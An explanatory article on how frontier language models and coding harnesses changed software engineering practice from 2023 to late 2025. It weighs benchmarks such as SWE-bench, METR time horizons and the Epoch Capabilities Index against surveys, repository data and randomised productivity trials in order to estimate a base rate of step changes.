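# How often new AI models have changed software engineering, and how to forecast the next change

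## What counts as a step change, and how it is measured

Large language models are AI systems trained on huge amounts of text, including source code, to predict what comes next. Since OpenAI released GPT-4 in March 2023, they have gone from suggesting lines of code and answering programming questions to writing and testing whole features. Companies release new models often, and most score somewhat better than their predecessors while programmers go on working much as before. Occasionally, a release coincides with a lasting change in how programmers produce software. The past frequency of such changes, called the base rate, is a natural starting point for forecasting the next one, but calculating it requires a definition of which changes count.

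A frontier model is one of the most capable general AI models available at a given date. A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. OpenAI released the first in September 2024. A model alone only turns text into more text, so to change a program it needs a harness, the software around it that supplies tools, memory and a working loop. Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex are harnesses. A model inside a harness can work as a coding agent, which repeatedly reads a project's files, edits code, runs commands and checks the results without a prompt at each step.

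### Jumps in models and changes in practice

People use "breakthrough" for both a change in a model and a change in what people do. A capability jump is a release whose measured ability exceeds what the earlier trend predicted for its date. By this definition, steady improvement contains no jumps, however fast it is. A step change in practice is a shift, within about six months, in the default way many professional developers produce code. A model can improve sharply on tests without changing how programmers work, perhaps because it costs too much or their employers forbid it. And a better harness can change how programmers work even when the model stays the same.

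The strict test for a step change in practice has four parts. First, developers must change what they do first with an ordinary task. Trying a tool or keeping it open in another window is not enough. Second, the change must reach many professionals. How many is partly a matter of judgement, but a few per cent is too few and a third is enough. Third, the change must happen within about six months. Fourth, at least two independent kinds of evidence must show it. Two surveys of the same website's readers count as one kind, because they share the same faults.

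The broad test requires only that a new way of working has become reliable enough for skilled leading users to use in real work, even if no one else has adopted it. Events should pass this test earlier and more often than the other, so a base rate built on it will be higher. Under either test, a shift counts whether it came from a model, a harness, a price cut or some mixture.

### SWE-bench

The most familiar measure of coding ability is SWE-bench, a benchmark (a standard set of test problems) from 2023. Each problem is a real issue, such as a bug report, from one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets the text of the issue and the code from before the fix, and must change the code to resolve the issue. It earns credit only if the changed code passes every one of a set of hidden tests. Some of these tests fail on the old code, while others check existing behaviour and should pass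 both before and after the change. In August 2024, OpenAI published SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 sound problems selected after three experts reviewed each of 1,699.

Many of the 500 problems also turned out to be flawed. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that engineers re-examined 138 problems that the company's o3 model did not solve consistently, and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them. In one case, the tests import a function by a name that the issue never mentions. About 82 of the 500 problems are therefore flawed, so a model that had never seen the answers would probably score no higher than about 84%, and the best score was already 80.9%. Models had also seen some of the answers. Every frontier model that OpenAI tested could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem text for some tasks. A gain of a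 few points near the ceiling may therefore come from memorization rather than better coding ability.

OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, and then withdrew the recommendation. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the benchmark's tasks are broken. Some have tests that reject correct work, and others have tests that accept incomplete work. Meanwhile, the share of SWE-bench Pro's public tasks that frontier models could solve had risen from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months.

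### The time horizon

METR, a research non-profit, measures AI ability in human working time. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025) defines a model's 50% time horizon as the time a human expert takes to complete tasks that the model completes with 50% probability.

METR first measures how long each task takes people. Professionals with about five years' experience on average attempt the tasks against the clock, and METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times as a task's length. In the original set of tasks, picking out the shell script from four file names takes a person 3 seconds, repairing the input files of a molecular simulation takes 9 minutes, and making a tool for testing trading strategies run 30 times faster takes 8 hours. When a task has no usable timing, METR uses an expert's estimate. *On the estimation and validity of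 AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, reports that 29% of the current 228 tasks rely on such estimates. The model then attempts every task several times inside a harness, and an automatic scorer marks each attempt as a pass or a failure.

METR fits a curve to those passes and failures:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−b(log2 h − log2 t)))

Here t is the task's human length, h is the 50% horizon and b is the slope. A computer finds the h and b that best match the model's record. When t equals h, the exponent is zero and P is one half. On a graph with task length along the bottom, on a scale where each equal step doubles the time, the formula draws a falling S-curve. To read off h, find the point where the curve crosses 50% and look straight down to the time axis. The slope determines how fast success falls away: each doubling of task length divides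 the odds of success by exp(b). For an imaginary model with a horizon of one hour and a slope of 0.6, the formula gives:

| Human length of task | 12 min | 30 min | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted success | 80% | 65% | 50% | 35% | 23% | 14% |

The same curve gives horizons at other success rates. Setting P to 80% and solving for t gives h × 2^(−1.39/b), which in this example is 12 minutes, a fifth of the 50% horizon. Kwa and colleagues found a similar gap in real models, with 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% ones.

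METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* rules out two common misreadings of the horizon. It is not how long an agent can run, because agents usually finish the tasks they complete several times faster than a person would. It is also not the share of jobs automated. The tasks come mostly from software, machine learning and cybersecurity, and have precise instructions and automatic scoring. The human times come from people new to the code, who are more like new contractors than established employees. When Kwa and colleagues compared groups on METR's own code, contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix issues than its maintainers did.

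A two-hour horizon also does not mean that a manager can hand over every task under two hours. One of the paper's main authors, writing for METR (2026), pointed out that some work is worth automating only at success rates of 98% or more. The 50% success rate is also an average over very uneven results. GPT-5, for example, had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, METR found that it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third and had mixed results on the rest.

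The estimates are also rough, especially for the best models, because estimating a horizon requires tasks both shorter and longer than the horizon itself. According to METR's *Time Horizon 1.1*, the current set has 31 tasks of eight hours or more, and METR has human timings for only five of them. METR calls estimates above 16 hours unreliable. The newsletter Understanding AI reported that the interval for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours, and a METR researcher called the measurement "extremely noisy". A few tasks can change a result. *How to game the METR plot* notes that Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved about 60% of tasks between one and two hours long but got a horizon of 59 minutes because it solved none between two and four hours.

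The choice of curve can also distort the measured horizon. As a check on its modelling, METR (2026) treated Claude Opus 4.6 as if it had passed every task under 15 minutes. This was strictly better than its real performance, yet its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9, because removing the failures on easy tasks made the fitted curve steeper, so it crossed 50% sooner. Nguyen and Fithian found that tasks hardly get harder for AI between 2 and 30 minutes of human time. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore a much smaller achievement than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both multiply the horizon by ten. Anyone looking for capability jumps has to allow for both effects, and a horizon 20% above the previous best is not evidence of a jump.

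The harness also has some effect on the measured time horizon. When METR moved its original tasks to new testing software, o3's estimated time horizon fell from 94 minutes to 78, and METR judged that o3 and GPT-4o were somewhat sensitive to the change. But *You’re gonna need a bigger boat (benchmark), METR* notes that METR found no significant difference when it ran Claude Opus 4.5 inside Claude Code. If the second result is more typical, a new harness could transform daily work and barely change the measured time horizon.

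### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Individual benchmarks go out of date quickly because each one can only distinguish between models within a limited range of ability. Weak and very weak models both score near 0%, and strong and very strong models both score near 100%. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) addresses this by putting many benchmarks on one scale. Its method underlies the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which the research group Epoch AI maintains.

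Epoch AI's *Methodology* uses a formula similar to METR's. It gives the expected score on a benchmark as 1/(1 + exp(−a(C − D))), where C is the model's capability, D the benchmark's difficulty and a its slope. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. The method estimates all three quantities together from published scores, without timing humans, so two models can be compared even if they never took the same test. Slopes vary a lot. WeirdML and ARC-AGI are about equally difficult on this scale, but raising a model's score from 20% to 80% takes about 35 ECI points of added capability on WeirdML and 13 on ARC-AGI.

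The ECI's units have no meaning by themselves. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and when it launched the index, a gain of 5 points corresponded to roughly a doubling of the time horizon. The index's main weakness here is that it gives each model a single number, which averages out the difference when a model is outstanding at code and average elsewhere. Ho and colleagues saw signs of this when Claude models did better on SWE-bench Verified than their general capability predicted. Epoch AI now also calculates a separate index for software engineering. Capability scores from the joined benchmarks tracked the logarithm of the time horizon closely (an R² of 0.85, where 1 is a perfect fit), but SWE-bench Verified alone predicted it worse than guessing the average would.

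ECI charts tend to look like straight lines, while time-horizon charts tend to curve sharply upward. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* argues that both show essentially the same trend on different scales. A claim that a model "jumped" is therefore incomplete without the scale and the trend that the model departed from.

### Evidence about practice

None of these measures records what programmers do. There are five main kinds of evidence for that, and each tends to mislead in a different way.

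Surveys can reach developers whose code outsiders will never see. Stack Overflow (2026), the question-and-answer site for programmers, found that 14% of respondents used AI agents at work daily in 2025 and 37% in April 2026. The rise is large, but these figures don't show whether it took six months or longer. The respondents are also volunteers. Our World in Data's *Share of professional software developers using AI tools* (2026) warns that Stack Overflow promotes its annual survey mainly through its own channels. In 2026 the survey also changed its question about AI and how it identifies professionals, so part of any difference from 2025 may be due to these changes. Developers can also use a tool without relying on it. *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source* (Khosravani and Mockus, 2026) cites a 2023 GitHub survey as a case of possible bias. In that survey, 92% of developers said they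 used AI coding tools, but hardly anyone would conclude that AI was by then the default author of their code.

Usage logs are a toolmaker's records of what people do with its product, so they capture behaviour rather than opinion. METR considers logs from an editor such as Cursor, or screen recordings, necessary for working out how much time people spend prompting, waiting and checking. But the companies own the logs and choose what to publish. Each company's logs also cover only its own customers, so growth in usage may come from people leaving a rival. A few heavy users running many agents at once can also raise the totals while everyone else works as before.

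Developers save work in commits, which are recorded sets of changes, and often propose it to a project through pull requests. Many agents sign one or the other, so their work can be counted in public code repositories. The usual error is undercounting. Khosravani and Mockus searched more than 180 million repositories and found 850,157 commits by Claude Code up to October 2025. Most adoption studies look only for the agent's own account, which would have turned up 3.3% of them. The leading agent also depends on whether commits or pull requests are counted. Codex was the largest by pull requests and almost absent from commits, and Claude Code was the reverse. Because these counts rely on signatures, a toolmaker that starts signing commits by default could create an apparent step change overnight.

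The choice of projects matters as much. *Agentic Much?* (2026) estimated that between 22% and 29% of 128,018 GitHub projects had adopted coding agents by February 2026, and judged the true figure more likely to be higher than lower. *Agentic Very Much!* (2026), a companion study, found adoption more than twice as high in projects created after August 2025. New projects may well show where practice is heading, but most professionals work on old code, and much of that code is private.

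Randomised trials are the best way to measure uplift, the change in a developer's speed or output that AI causes. METR asked experienced open-source developers to list their upcoming tasks, then allowed AI on a random selection of them. With the tools of early 2025, tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed, with an interval from 2% to 39%. Starting in August 2025, METR repeated the trial with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks (METR, 2026). Returning participants took 18% less time when AI was allowed and new recruits took 4% less, though both intervals included zero.

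METR considers even those later figures unreliable because some developers refused to join rather than work without AI, and 30% to 50% of participants said they held back tasks they would not want to do by hand. One avoided submitting issues that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. A pay cut from $150 to $50 an hour probably made this worse. Developers who ran several agents at once also struggled to say how long each task had taken. The trial lost the people and tasks that gained most from AI, and it will lose more of them as the tools improve, so the method is weakest when practice is changing. It also measures speed rather than habit, and developers can adopt a tool as their default even while it slows them down.

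Personal testimony in blog posts, interviews and talks appears sooner than other evidence and is often the only kind that explains why somebody changed how they work. One participant told METR that going back to the old way was like "trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. But enthusiasts write more than people who are indifferent, and METR has found that developers' estimates of their own speed-up are quite unreliable. Detailed accounts of finished work can be enough for the broad test, which concerns only leading users. For the strict test, testimony is most useful for dating a shift that surveys or repository data confirm.

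## 2023 to mid-2024: autocomplete and chat

At the start of 2023, developers who programmed with AI mostly used GitHub Copilot or ChatGPT. Copilot, an add-on for code editors that went on general sale in June 2022, suggested the rest of a line or a whole function as the developer typed. The developer could accept a suggestion with one keystroke. Copilot ran on Codex, an OpenAI model that shares only its name with the later harness. ChatGPT, which OpenAI released in November 2022, answered questions in a browser. A developer could paste in an error message or describe a function, then copy the answer into the editor. Neither tool could search a project or run the program to see whether the code worked, so the developer still did both.

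Programmers used Copilot to speed up work they understood and to explore when they were unsure how to proceed, but understanding and correcting its suggestions could use up the time saved, according to the research review in *Examining Computer-Science Students’ Metacognitive Beliefs and Reported Practices in Verifying AI-Generated Code*. *Sea Change in Software Development* (2023) reports that the share of suggestions developers accepted was still rising after six months of use. Yu and colleagues, cited in *Developers and generative AI*, found that GitHub code labelled by developers as AI-written was usually short and fairly simple, and tended to come from small projects.

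OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023. OpenAI reported that it solved 67% of HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises, up from 48% for GPT-3.5. It also reported that GPT-4 solved 31 of 41 easy practice problems from the interview-preparation site LeetCode, up from 12, but only 3 of 45 hard ones, up from none. A request for a single function therefore became much more likely to produce working code. Subscribers paying $20 a month used GPT-4 in the same ChatGPT window as before, and free users stayed on GPT-3.5.

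### A year without a better model

For almost a year after GPT-4 came out, no model scored higher on Epoch AI's ECI. GPT-4 scores 126.2, with a 90% interval of 120.8 to 130.1. Anthropic's Claude 2, released in July 2023, scores 119.5, and OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo, released that November, scores 126.0. The first model to score higher was Claude 3 Opus, released on 29 February 2024, at 126.5. The intervals are several points wide, so a 0.3-point lead is too small to show that it was better than GPT-4. GPT-4o, released in May 2024, reached only 128.8.

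Part of the explanation is that GPT-4 was unusually strong for its date. Epoch AI fits a straight line, rising 6 points a year, through the record-setting releases from before the switch to reasoning models. GPT-4 sits about 3 points above that line and Claude 3 Opus nearly 3 points below it, so the rest of the industry spent much of the year catching up. It is harder to say whether GPT-4 was a capability jump, because a jump has to exceed an earlier trend and Epoch AI's line starts with GPT-4. GPT-4 did score 13 points above the June 2023 version of GPT-3.5, which looks like a large step.

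Models gained longer context windows, the amount of text they can take in at once, measured in tokens (words or pieces of words). The largest version of GPT-4 accepted about 32,000 tokens, GPT-4 Turbo 128,000 and Claude 3 Opus 200,000. Developers could now paste in dozens of files instead of a few. However, the first serious tests on real projects suggested that longer context windows alone would not help much.

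### Why AI could not yet fix real software

*SWE-bench* (Jimenez, Yang et al., 2023) tested models on the original 2,294 problems. The projects averaged 438,000 lines of code, far too many for any model to read, so a search program picked out files that shared words with the issue. The model read the issue and those files, then wrote its whole change in one reply, with no way to look around the project, test its work or try again. Claude 2 did best, solving 1.96%. It was not working as an agent, though people often quote its score as the starting point for coding agents.

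One obstacle was finding the right code. When the search program could supply up to 27,000 tokens, it missed every file that needed editing in almost half the cases. But even when given exactly the right files, Claude 2 solved only 4.8% of cases, and cutting those files down to the lines around the necessary edit raised this only to 5.9%. Extra text also lowered Claude 2's score, from 1.96% with 13,000 tokens of retrieved code to 1.22% with 50,000, even though the longer input contained more of the right files.

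The changes were also poor. Only 43% of Claude 2's answers were well enough formed for the standard patching program to apply them. In runs where the right files were supplied, those that did apply averaged 20 lines, compared with 44 for the human fixes to the same issues. Models rarely edited more than one file. In a problem from Sphinx, a documentation tool, a model the researchers had trained for this kind of work edited the correct function but made it behave as if an optional setting were always on. The change failed a hidden test that turns the setting off, and the model, unlike a programmer, did not run tests and try again.

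In March 2024 the start-up Cognition announced Devin, an agent that could do this. Devin received the whole project and had 45 minutes for each problem. Cognition's *SWE-bench technical report* (2024) says that Devin solved 79 (13.86%) of 570 randomly chosen problems. 72% of its successes took more than ten minutes, which suggests that repeated attempts helped. In one successful run, Devin copied a faulty suggestion from the issue, ran the tests, saw the errors and corrected its code.

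The rise from 1.96% to 13.86% reflects changes in both model and method. Cognition acknowledges that the earlier results are not strictly comparable, and The Decoder's *Cognition unveils AI powered software developer Devin for better programming* notes that the comparison omitted Claude 3 and GPT-4 Turbo. Claude 3 Opus, tested with the older single-reply method, solved 3.79%, so better models had added less than two percentage points since Claude 2.

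In *SWE-agent*, Yang, Jimenez and colleagues (2024) kept the model fixed to separate its effect from that of the software around it. They gave GPT-4 Turbo a harness with commands for searching, viewing and editing files, and its score on the full benchmark rose from 1.31% to 12.47%. Devin's score, from a sample of 570 problems, has a margin of error of about 3 points either way, so the two results are statistically indistinguishable. GPT-4 Turbo dated from November 2023, so developers could have got most of the apparent improvement of spring 2024 from a model they already had by building the right software around it.

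On an easier subset of 300 problems, Yang and colleagues also tried GPT-4 Turbo with nothing more than a command line:

| How GPT-4 Turbo worked | Problems solved | Average cost per solved problem |
|---|---|---|
| One reply, with retrieved files | 2.7% | $0.13 |
| Agent with a plain command line | 11.0% | $1.46 |
| Agent with the SWE-agent harness | 18.0% | $1.67 |

Roughly half of the gain came from letting the model act and see the results, and the other half from tools that suited it. The agent scored lower with a search tool that showed one match at a time, as ordinary editors do, than with no special search tool (12.0% against 15.7%), because it tended to step through every match until it ran out of budget or context. Showing it whole files instead of 100 lines at a time cut its score to 12.7%. Even with a good harness, an agent needed a capable model. Llama 3 and DeepSeek Coder, two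 models with freely downloadable weights, did poorly as agents, and Llama 3 could take in only 8,000 tokens.

Even the best agents failed on about six problems in seven. They often found part of an answer and stopped. When asked to add an option to every dataset loader in a machine-learning library, Devin added it to several but missed two. In a mathematics library, it edited the wrong class and changed one comparison operator when the fix required changing four. A developer who delegated such work would have had to review all seven attempts to find the correct one, without the hidden tests the researchers used. Few developers could try Devin, since Cognition offered it only to selected people from a waiting list. Professional practice had not noticeably changed, although the score on a leading benchmark had risen sevenfold.

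### Adoption while the frontier was flat

Meanwhile, autocomplete and chat kept spreading. In Stack Overflow's survey of May 2023, 44% of respondents said they used AI tools in their development work, and a year later 62% did. The share who used the tools or planned to use them rose only from 70% to 76%, so most of the growth seems to have come from people who already planned in 2023 to use them. The best available model hardly improved during that year. As in the later surveys, the respondents were volunteers, and occasional users counted the same as constant ones.

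Daniotti and colleagues (2026), in *Who is using AI to code?*, measured AI's contribution by training a classifier to distinguish human-written Python functions from AI-written ones. Most of their human examples dated from 2018, before capable models existed. To get matching AI examples, they had one language model describe each human function in English and a second write a new function from the description. The two sets therefore did the same jobs and differed mainly in who wrote them. When given one function of each kind, the classifier rates the AI-written one as more likely to be AI-written 96% of the time.

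Such a detector makes errors in both directions, which would distort a simple count. The 2025 preprint of the study gives the correction:

AI share = (share flagged − false-positive rate) / (true-positive rate − false-positive rate)

AI's estimated share of the code that American developers contributed to open-source projects rose from around 5% in 2022 to 29% in the last quarter of 2024, according to the Complexity Science Hub's *AI is already writing almost one-third of new software code*, which summarizes a study whose lead author works there. The study applied a detector of AI-written functions to code that 100,097 American developers and 60,000 developers in five other countries had contributed from 2019 to 2024. Because detectors make mistakes, the share of functions they flag can differ from the share that AI wrote. For example, if a detector catches 95% of AI-written functions, wrongly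 flags 5% of human ones, and flags 30% of all functions, the estimated AI share is (30 − 5)/(95 − 5), or about 28%.

Daniotti and colleagues report that the curve rises sharply after the launches of Copilot, ChatGPT and what they call second-generation language models, identified in the preprint as GPT-4. This is good evidence that releases affect behaviour, but weak evidence about GPT-4 in particular. It came out only 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so people still discovering ChatGPT could have produced much of the rise. The detector may also account for part of the increases. It was trained on output from GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and GPT-4o mini, and may be worse at recognising code from the older model behind Copilot. If so, a developer who switched from Copilot to ChatGPT would appear to use more AI even if the real amount stayed the same.

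The AI-written share of new Python functions in the American sample also rose gradually, from 5% to 29% over the two to three years to the end of 2024. That averages about five percentage points every six months, and part of the rise came after mid-2024, when Claude 3.5 Sonnet and other models had overtaken GPT-4. The sample covers only public Python code, though according to the paper, Microsoft and Amazon had reported similar shares for their own code.

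### What the early trials measured

The best-known experiment of the period took place before GPT-4 existed. Peng, Kalliamvakou and colleagues (2023), in *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity*, hired 95 freelance programmers in May and June 2022 and gave a random 45 of them access to Copilot. Everyone had to write a simple web server in JavaScript as fast as possible, with higher pay for faster work. The task was complete when the code passed 12 tests. Among the 35 in each group who finished, Copilot users took 71 minutes on average and the others took 161, a reduction of 55.8% (95% interval, 21% to 89%).

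The effect was probably real, but the task suited Copilot. It was short, started from a blank function and resembled code that appeared many times in the model's training data. The participants had no large codebase to understand and no colleagues to satisfy. Three of the four authors worked for GitHub or its owner, Microsoft. The participants guessed that Copilot had made them 35% more productive, so in this case developers underestimated the benefit.

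Field experiments gave a smaller and less certain figure. *The Effects of Generative AI on High-Skilled Work* (Cui, Demirer and colleagues, 2025) analysed trials in which Microsoft, Accenture and a large electronics manufacturer gave Copilot to randomly chosen developers before everyone else. The companies designed and ran the trials themselves, according to MIT Sloan. Across 4,867 developers doing their normal jobs, access to Copilot increased the number of completed tasks by 26%. The standard error was 10.3 percentage points, which gives a 95% interval from about 6% to 46%, and results varied between companies, according to the published version. Less experienced developers were more likely to adopt the tool and gained more from it.

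Daniotti and colleagues found a much smaller effect when they compared the same developers at different times. Going from no AI-written code to 29% was associated with 3.6% more commits per quarter. The gain came entirely from experienced developers, although newcomers used AI more. This contradicts the field experiments on who benefits, possibly because the methods differ. A commit is not a finished task, and errors in detecting AI-written code push the estimated effect towards zero. Daniotti and colleagues calculate that the experiments imply a productivity gain of 6% to 16% at the same level of use.

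These results make it plausible that autocomplete was worth having, which helps explain why adoption continued without better models. They provide little evidence about what GPT-4 added. Peng and colleagues finished their experiment nine months before GPT-4's release, and the Microsoft trial also began before it, in September 2022. All the trials tested code completion, whereas most people first used GPT-4 as a chatbot.

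### GPT-4 under the two tests

GPT-4 fails the strict test for a step change in practice. Enough people were using AI tools, since 44% of Stack Overflow's respondents used them within two months of its release. But these people mostly went on writing code themselves, with AI finishing their lines or answering their questions. Copilot had introduced the habit of accepting suggestions all day by mid-2022, so even if that habit counts as a new default, it predates GPT-4. The surveys and repository data also show no sharp change that clearly belongs to the six months after March 2023.

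Whether GPT-4 passes the broad test is less clear, because that test requires only that skilled leading users gained a new and reliable way of working. Users could reasonably expect a complete function or short script from GPT-4 to run, which happened much less often with GPT-3.5. Someone who values reliability above novelty could count that as a pass. But users still described what they wanted, copied the answer and tested it by hand, just as they had with ChatGPT in December 2022, so GPT-4 is better understood as speeding the spread of habits that were already forming. If any release of this period started a new way of working, it was more likely ChatGPT, which came out three and a half months before the record used here begins. A base rate that starts in March 2023 therefore just misses a probable event under the broad test, and includes at most one doubtful event in its first year.

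## Mid-2024 to October 2025: better models in editors, and the first working agents

Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet on 20 June 2024 and an improved version under the same name that October. The first version beat GPT-4o by only about a point on the ECI, but the model was unusually good at code. In February 2025 it still led SWE-Lancer, a benchmark OpenAI built from freelance programming jobs, according to Maginative's *Anthropic Unveils Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code*.

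Many developers used it in Cursor, an editor based on Microsoft's VS Code. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traces the change in editors to September 2023, when Cursor and GitHub Copilot added a chat window in which the model could read the project. During 2024, Cursor also began editing several files in response to one request. To rename a setting, for instance, a programmer has to edit the file that defines it, every file that reads it, and the tests. With ChatGPT, that meant pasting in each file and copying back each answer. In Cursor, the programmer described the change once and then accepted or rejected the proposed edits. The programmer still ran the code, read any errors and asked for another attempt.

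### Reasoning models and training on checkable tasks

OpenAI released its first reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024 and the full o1 in December. Each release raised the record on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) by about six points, the two largest increases in this period. Yet daily programming changed little. In *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025), 16 developers could use any AI tool they chose, starting in February 2025. They mostly used Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, although o1 scored higher than both on the ECI. Cursor's settings may have influenced that choice, and 16 people are a small sample, but evidence to the contrary is hard to find.

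Part of the reason is that o1 was slow, and at launch ChatGPT subscribers could send o1-preview only 30 messages a week. It could work through a difficult bug, but users still had to collect the relevant code and copy the answer back into their project. *Agents Write Code Faster, Cheaper*, a review of 2025 from the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives o1 and its successors more credit. It reports that reasoning models immediately improved coding and cut costs, because a reasoning model could plan a job and leave the steps to cheaper models. That mattered to people building agents, but few programmers used agents at the end of 2024.

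The larger effect of o1 was probably indirect, and came from OpenAI's use of reinforcement learning to train it. Language models first learn by imitating text. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, receives a score for each attempt, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever scored well. Code suits this method because a computer can score attempts by running tests, so a model can practise on huge numbers of problems without human marking.

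The Chinese company DeepSeek published the details of one version with its R1 model in January 2025. Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a bug and 4 pass the tests. A pass scores 1 and a failure 0, so the average is 0.25. Each attempt then counts by how far it lies from that average:

weight = score − average score of the group

The passing attempts get a weight of +0.75 and the failures −0.25. (DeepSeek also divides by the spread of the scores, which changes the size of the weights but not their sign.) Training makes the steps in the passing attempts more likely and those in the failures less likely. If all 16 attempts pass or all 16 fail, every weight is zero and the model learns nothing, so trainers need problems the model solves some of the time.

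An attempt can be a whole session in which the model searches a project, edits a file, runs the tests, reads an error and tries something else. The final test result determines the score, so nobody has to judge which searches were useful. These sessions give a model practice at what the agents of early 2024 did badly, including recovering from its own mistakes. Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, recalled in a post quoted by Willison (2025) that at the end of 2024 Claude still struggled to write terminal commands without misplacing special characters, and that it worked for "seconds or minutes at a time". An agent issues such commands constantly, so it could not get far until the model wrote them correctly. The companies have published little about how they trained their coding models, so nobody outside them can say how much of the later improvement came from this method.

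### Coding agents become products

Anthropic released Claude 3.7 Sonnet and a limited preview of Claude Code on 24 February 2025. Developers started Claude Code in a terminal, a window for typing commands, and told it what they wanted. It worked through the coding agent's loop, writing tests as well as running them, as Analytics India Magazine reported at the time. Developers watched, approved steps and read the result. Five days earlier, Cursor had made its agent the default mode, which brought the same loop to programmers who preferred to stay in an editor.

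Devin had worked in a similar loop a year before, but few people had access to it and it failed on most tasks. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was better at the work. It set a new record on SWE-bench Verified, and Cognition, Devin's maker, called it "far better than any other model at planning code changes", according to Maginative. Cognition's praise is weak evidence because it was selling a product that used such models.

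On 2 February of the same month, Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, coined the term "vibe coding" for describing a program to an AI and accepting the code without really reading it. He was using Cursor with a Claude Sonnet model, as Claude Code did not yet exist, and he recommended the practice only for throwaway projects. The term soon spread to almost any programming by prompt, and companies such as Lovable and Replit marketed vibe coding to people who could not program. For professionals, the important difference is whether anyone checks the code, so a developer who gives a task to an agent and then reviews every line is not vibe coding in Karpathy's sense.

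In May 2025, three releases within a week let developers hand more work to AI agents. On 16 May OpenAI launched Codex, which ran on OpenAI's computers, so a developer could assign a task in a browser and come back later to a finished pull request. Three days later GitHub introduced an agent that developers could assign issues to, just as they would to a colleague. It worked on a virtual machine and submitted a draft for review. On 22 May Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 and opened Claude Code to everyone.

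OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August and a version specialised for Codex in September. Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 29 September and added checkpoints to Claude Code so that developers could undo an agent's changes. These releases improved existing tools but did not introduce a new way of working comparable to the first agents.

### Where the index and practice parted

| Release | Date | ECI | Highest so far? | Main change for programmers |
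|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 130.0 | Yes | Better edits across several files |
| o1-mini | September 2024 | 136.6 | Yes | Better answers to hard questions |
| o1 | December 2024 | 142.7 | Yes | Better answers to hard questions |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 141.8 | No | Preview of Claude Code |
| Claude Opus 4 | May 2025 | 143.0 | No | Claude Code open to everyone |
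| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 150.0 | Yes | A stronger model for Codex |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 2025 | 146.9 | No | Longer agent sessions, easier to undo |

The new way of working arrived with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which scored slightly below o1 on the ECI. The two models' intervals overlap, so they may have been equally capable, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet clearly did not raise the best score by much. A forecast based only on the ECI would have expected programming to change in late 2024, when o1 came out.

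The mismatch is smaller from a programmer's point of view. A new model sets a record only if it beats every earlier model, but programmers compare it with the one already in their editor. Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 7.5 points higher than the October version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which was a larger improvement than either of the o1 gains. It also set a record on SWE-bench Verified. An index of general ability can therefore miss an improvement that matters to programmers, even when the improvement comes partly from the model.

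The timing of adoption also depended on more than the models. Demirer and colleagues dated each GitHub user's adoption of Claude Code by the first time they saved a CLAUDE.md file, which holds instructions for the agent, and of Codex by their first pull request with its label. New Claude Code users increased sharply around the release of Opus 4, but Anthropic opened Claude Code to everyone on the same day, so it is impossible to separate the effects of the better model and the wider access. The cause is clearer for Codex. Adoption jumped in early June, when OpenAI gave the agent internet access, and then stayed roughly level through the release of GPT-5, even though GPT-5 raised the ECI record by 2.5 points. Internet access was a change to the harness that let Codex download missing software packages and look up documentation, which a better model alone would not have allowed.

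### METR's trial of early 2025

Better tools and growing adoption do not show that developers were working faster. The most careful test of whether they were is METR's randomised trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Becker and colleagues recruited 16 regular contributors to large open-source projects. On average, these developers had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 commits to it. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code and had strict standards for contributions.

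The developers listed real bugs, features and other work as their tasks, and split anything longer than about two hours. They estimated how long each task would take with and without AI, and METR then randomly chose which tasks they could use AI for. On those tasks, they could use any AI tool or none. METR gave them Cursor Pro and some basic training. The developers recorded their screens and reported their working time, including time spent on corrections after a colleague's review. Setting the tasks before the random assignment avoided a weakness of earlier field experiments, in which AI could raise the number of finished tasks just by leading people to split work into smaller pieces.

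Becker and colleagues defined the effect as:

S = (average time with AI allowed / average time with AI forbidden) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time. Comparing the raw averages for 136 tasks with AI and 110 without gives +34%. But the tasks with AI happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own estimates. After adjusting for this, tasks took 19% longer with AI, although the lower end of the interval is close to no slowdown.

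Before the study, the developers expected AI to cut their time by 24%, and even afterwards they thought it had cut it by 20%. On a task that takes 100 minutes by hand, they would have thought AI reduced the time to 80 minutes, when on average it took 119. Outside experts were further off, with economists predicting a 39% saving and machine-learning specialists 38%. The developers could tell which tasks were long, as their estimates for individual tasks correlated fairly well with the results (0.64 with AI and 0.59 without), but they misjudged how AI affected the time those tasks took.

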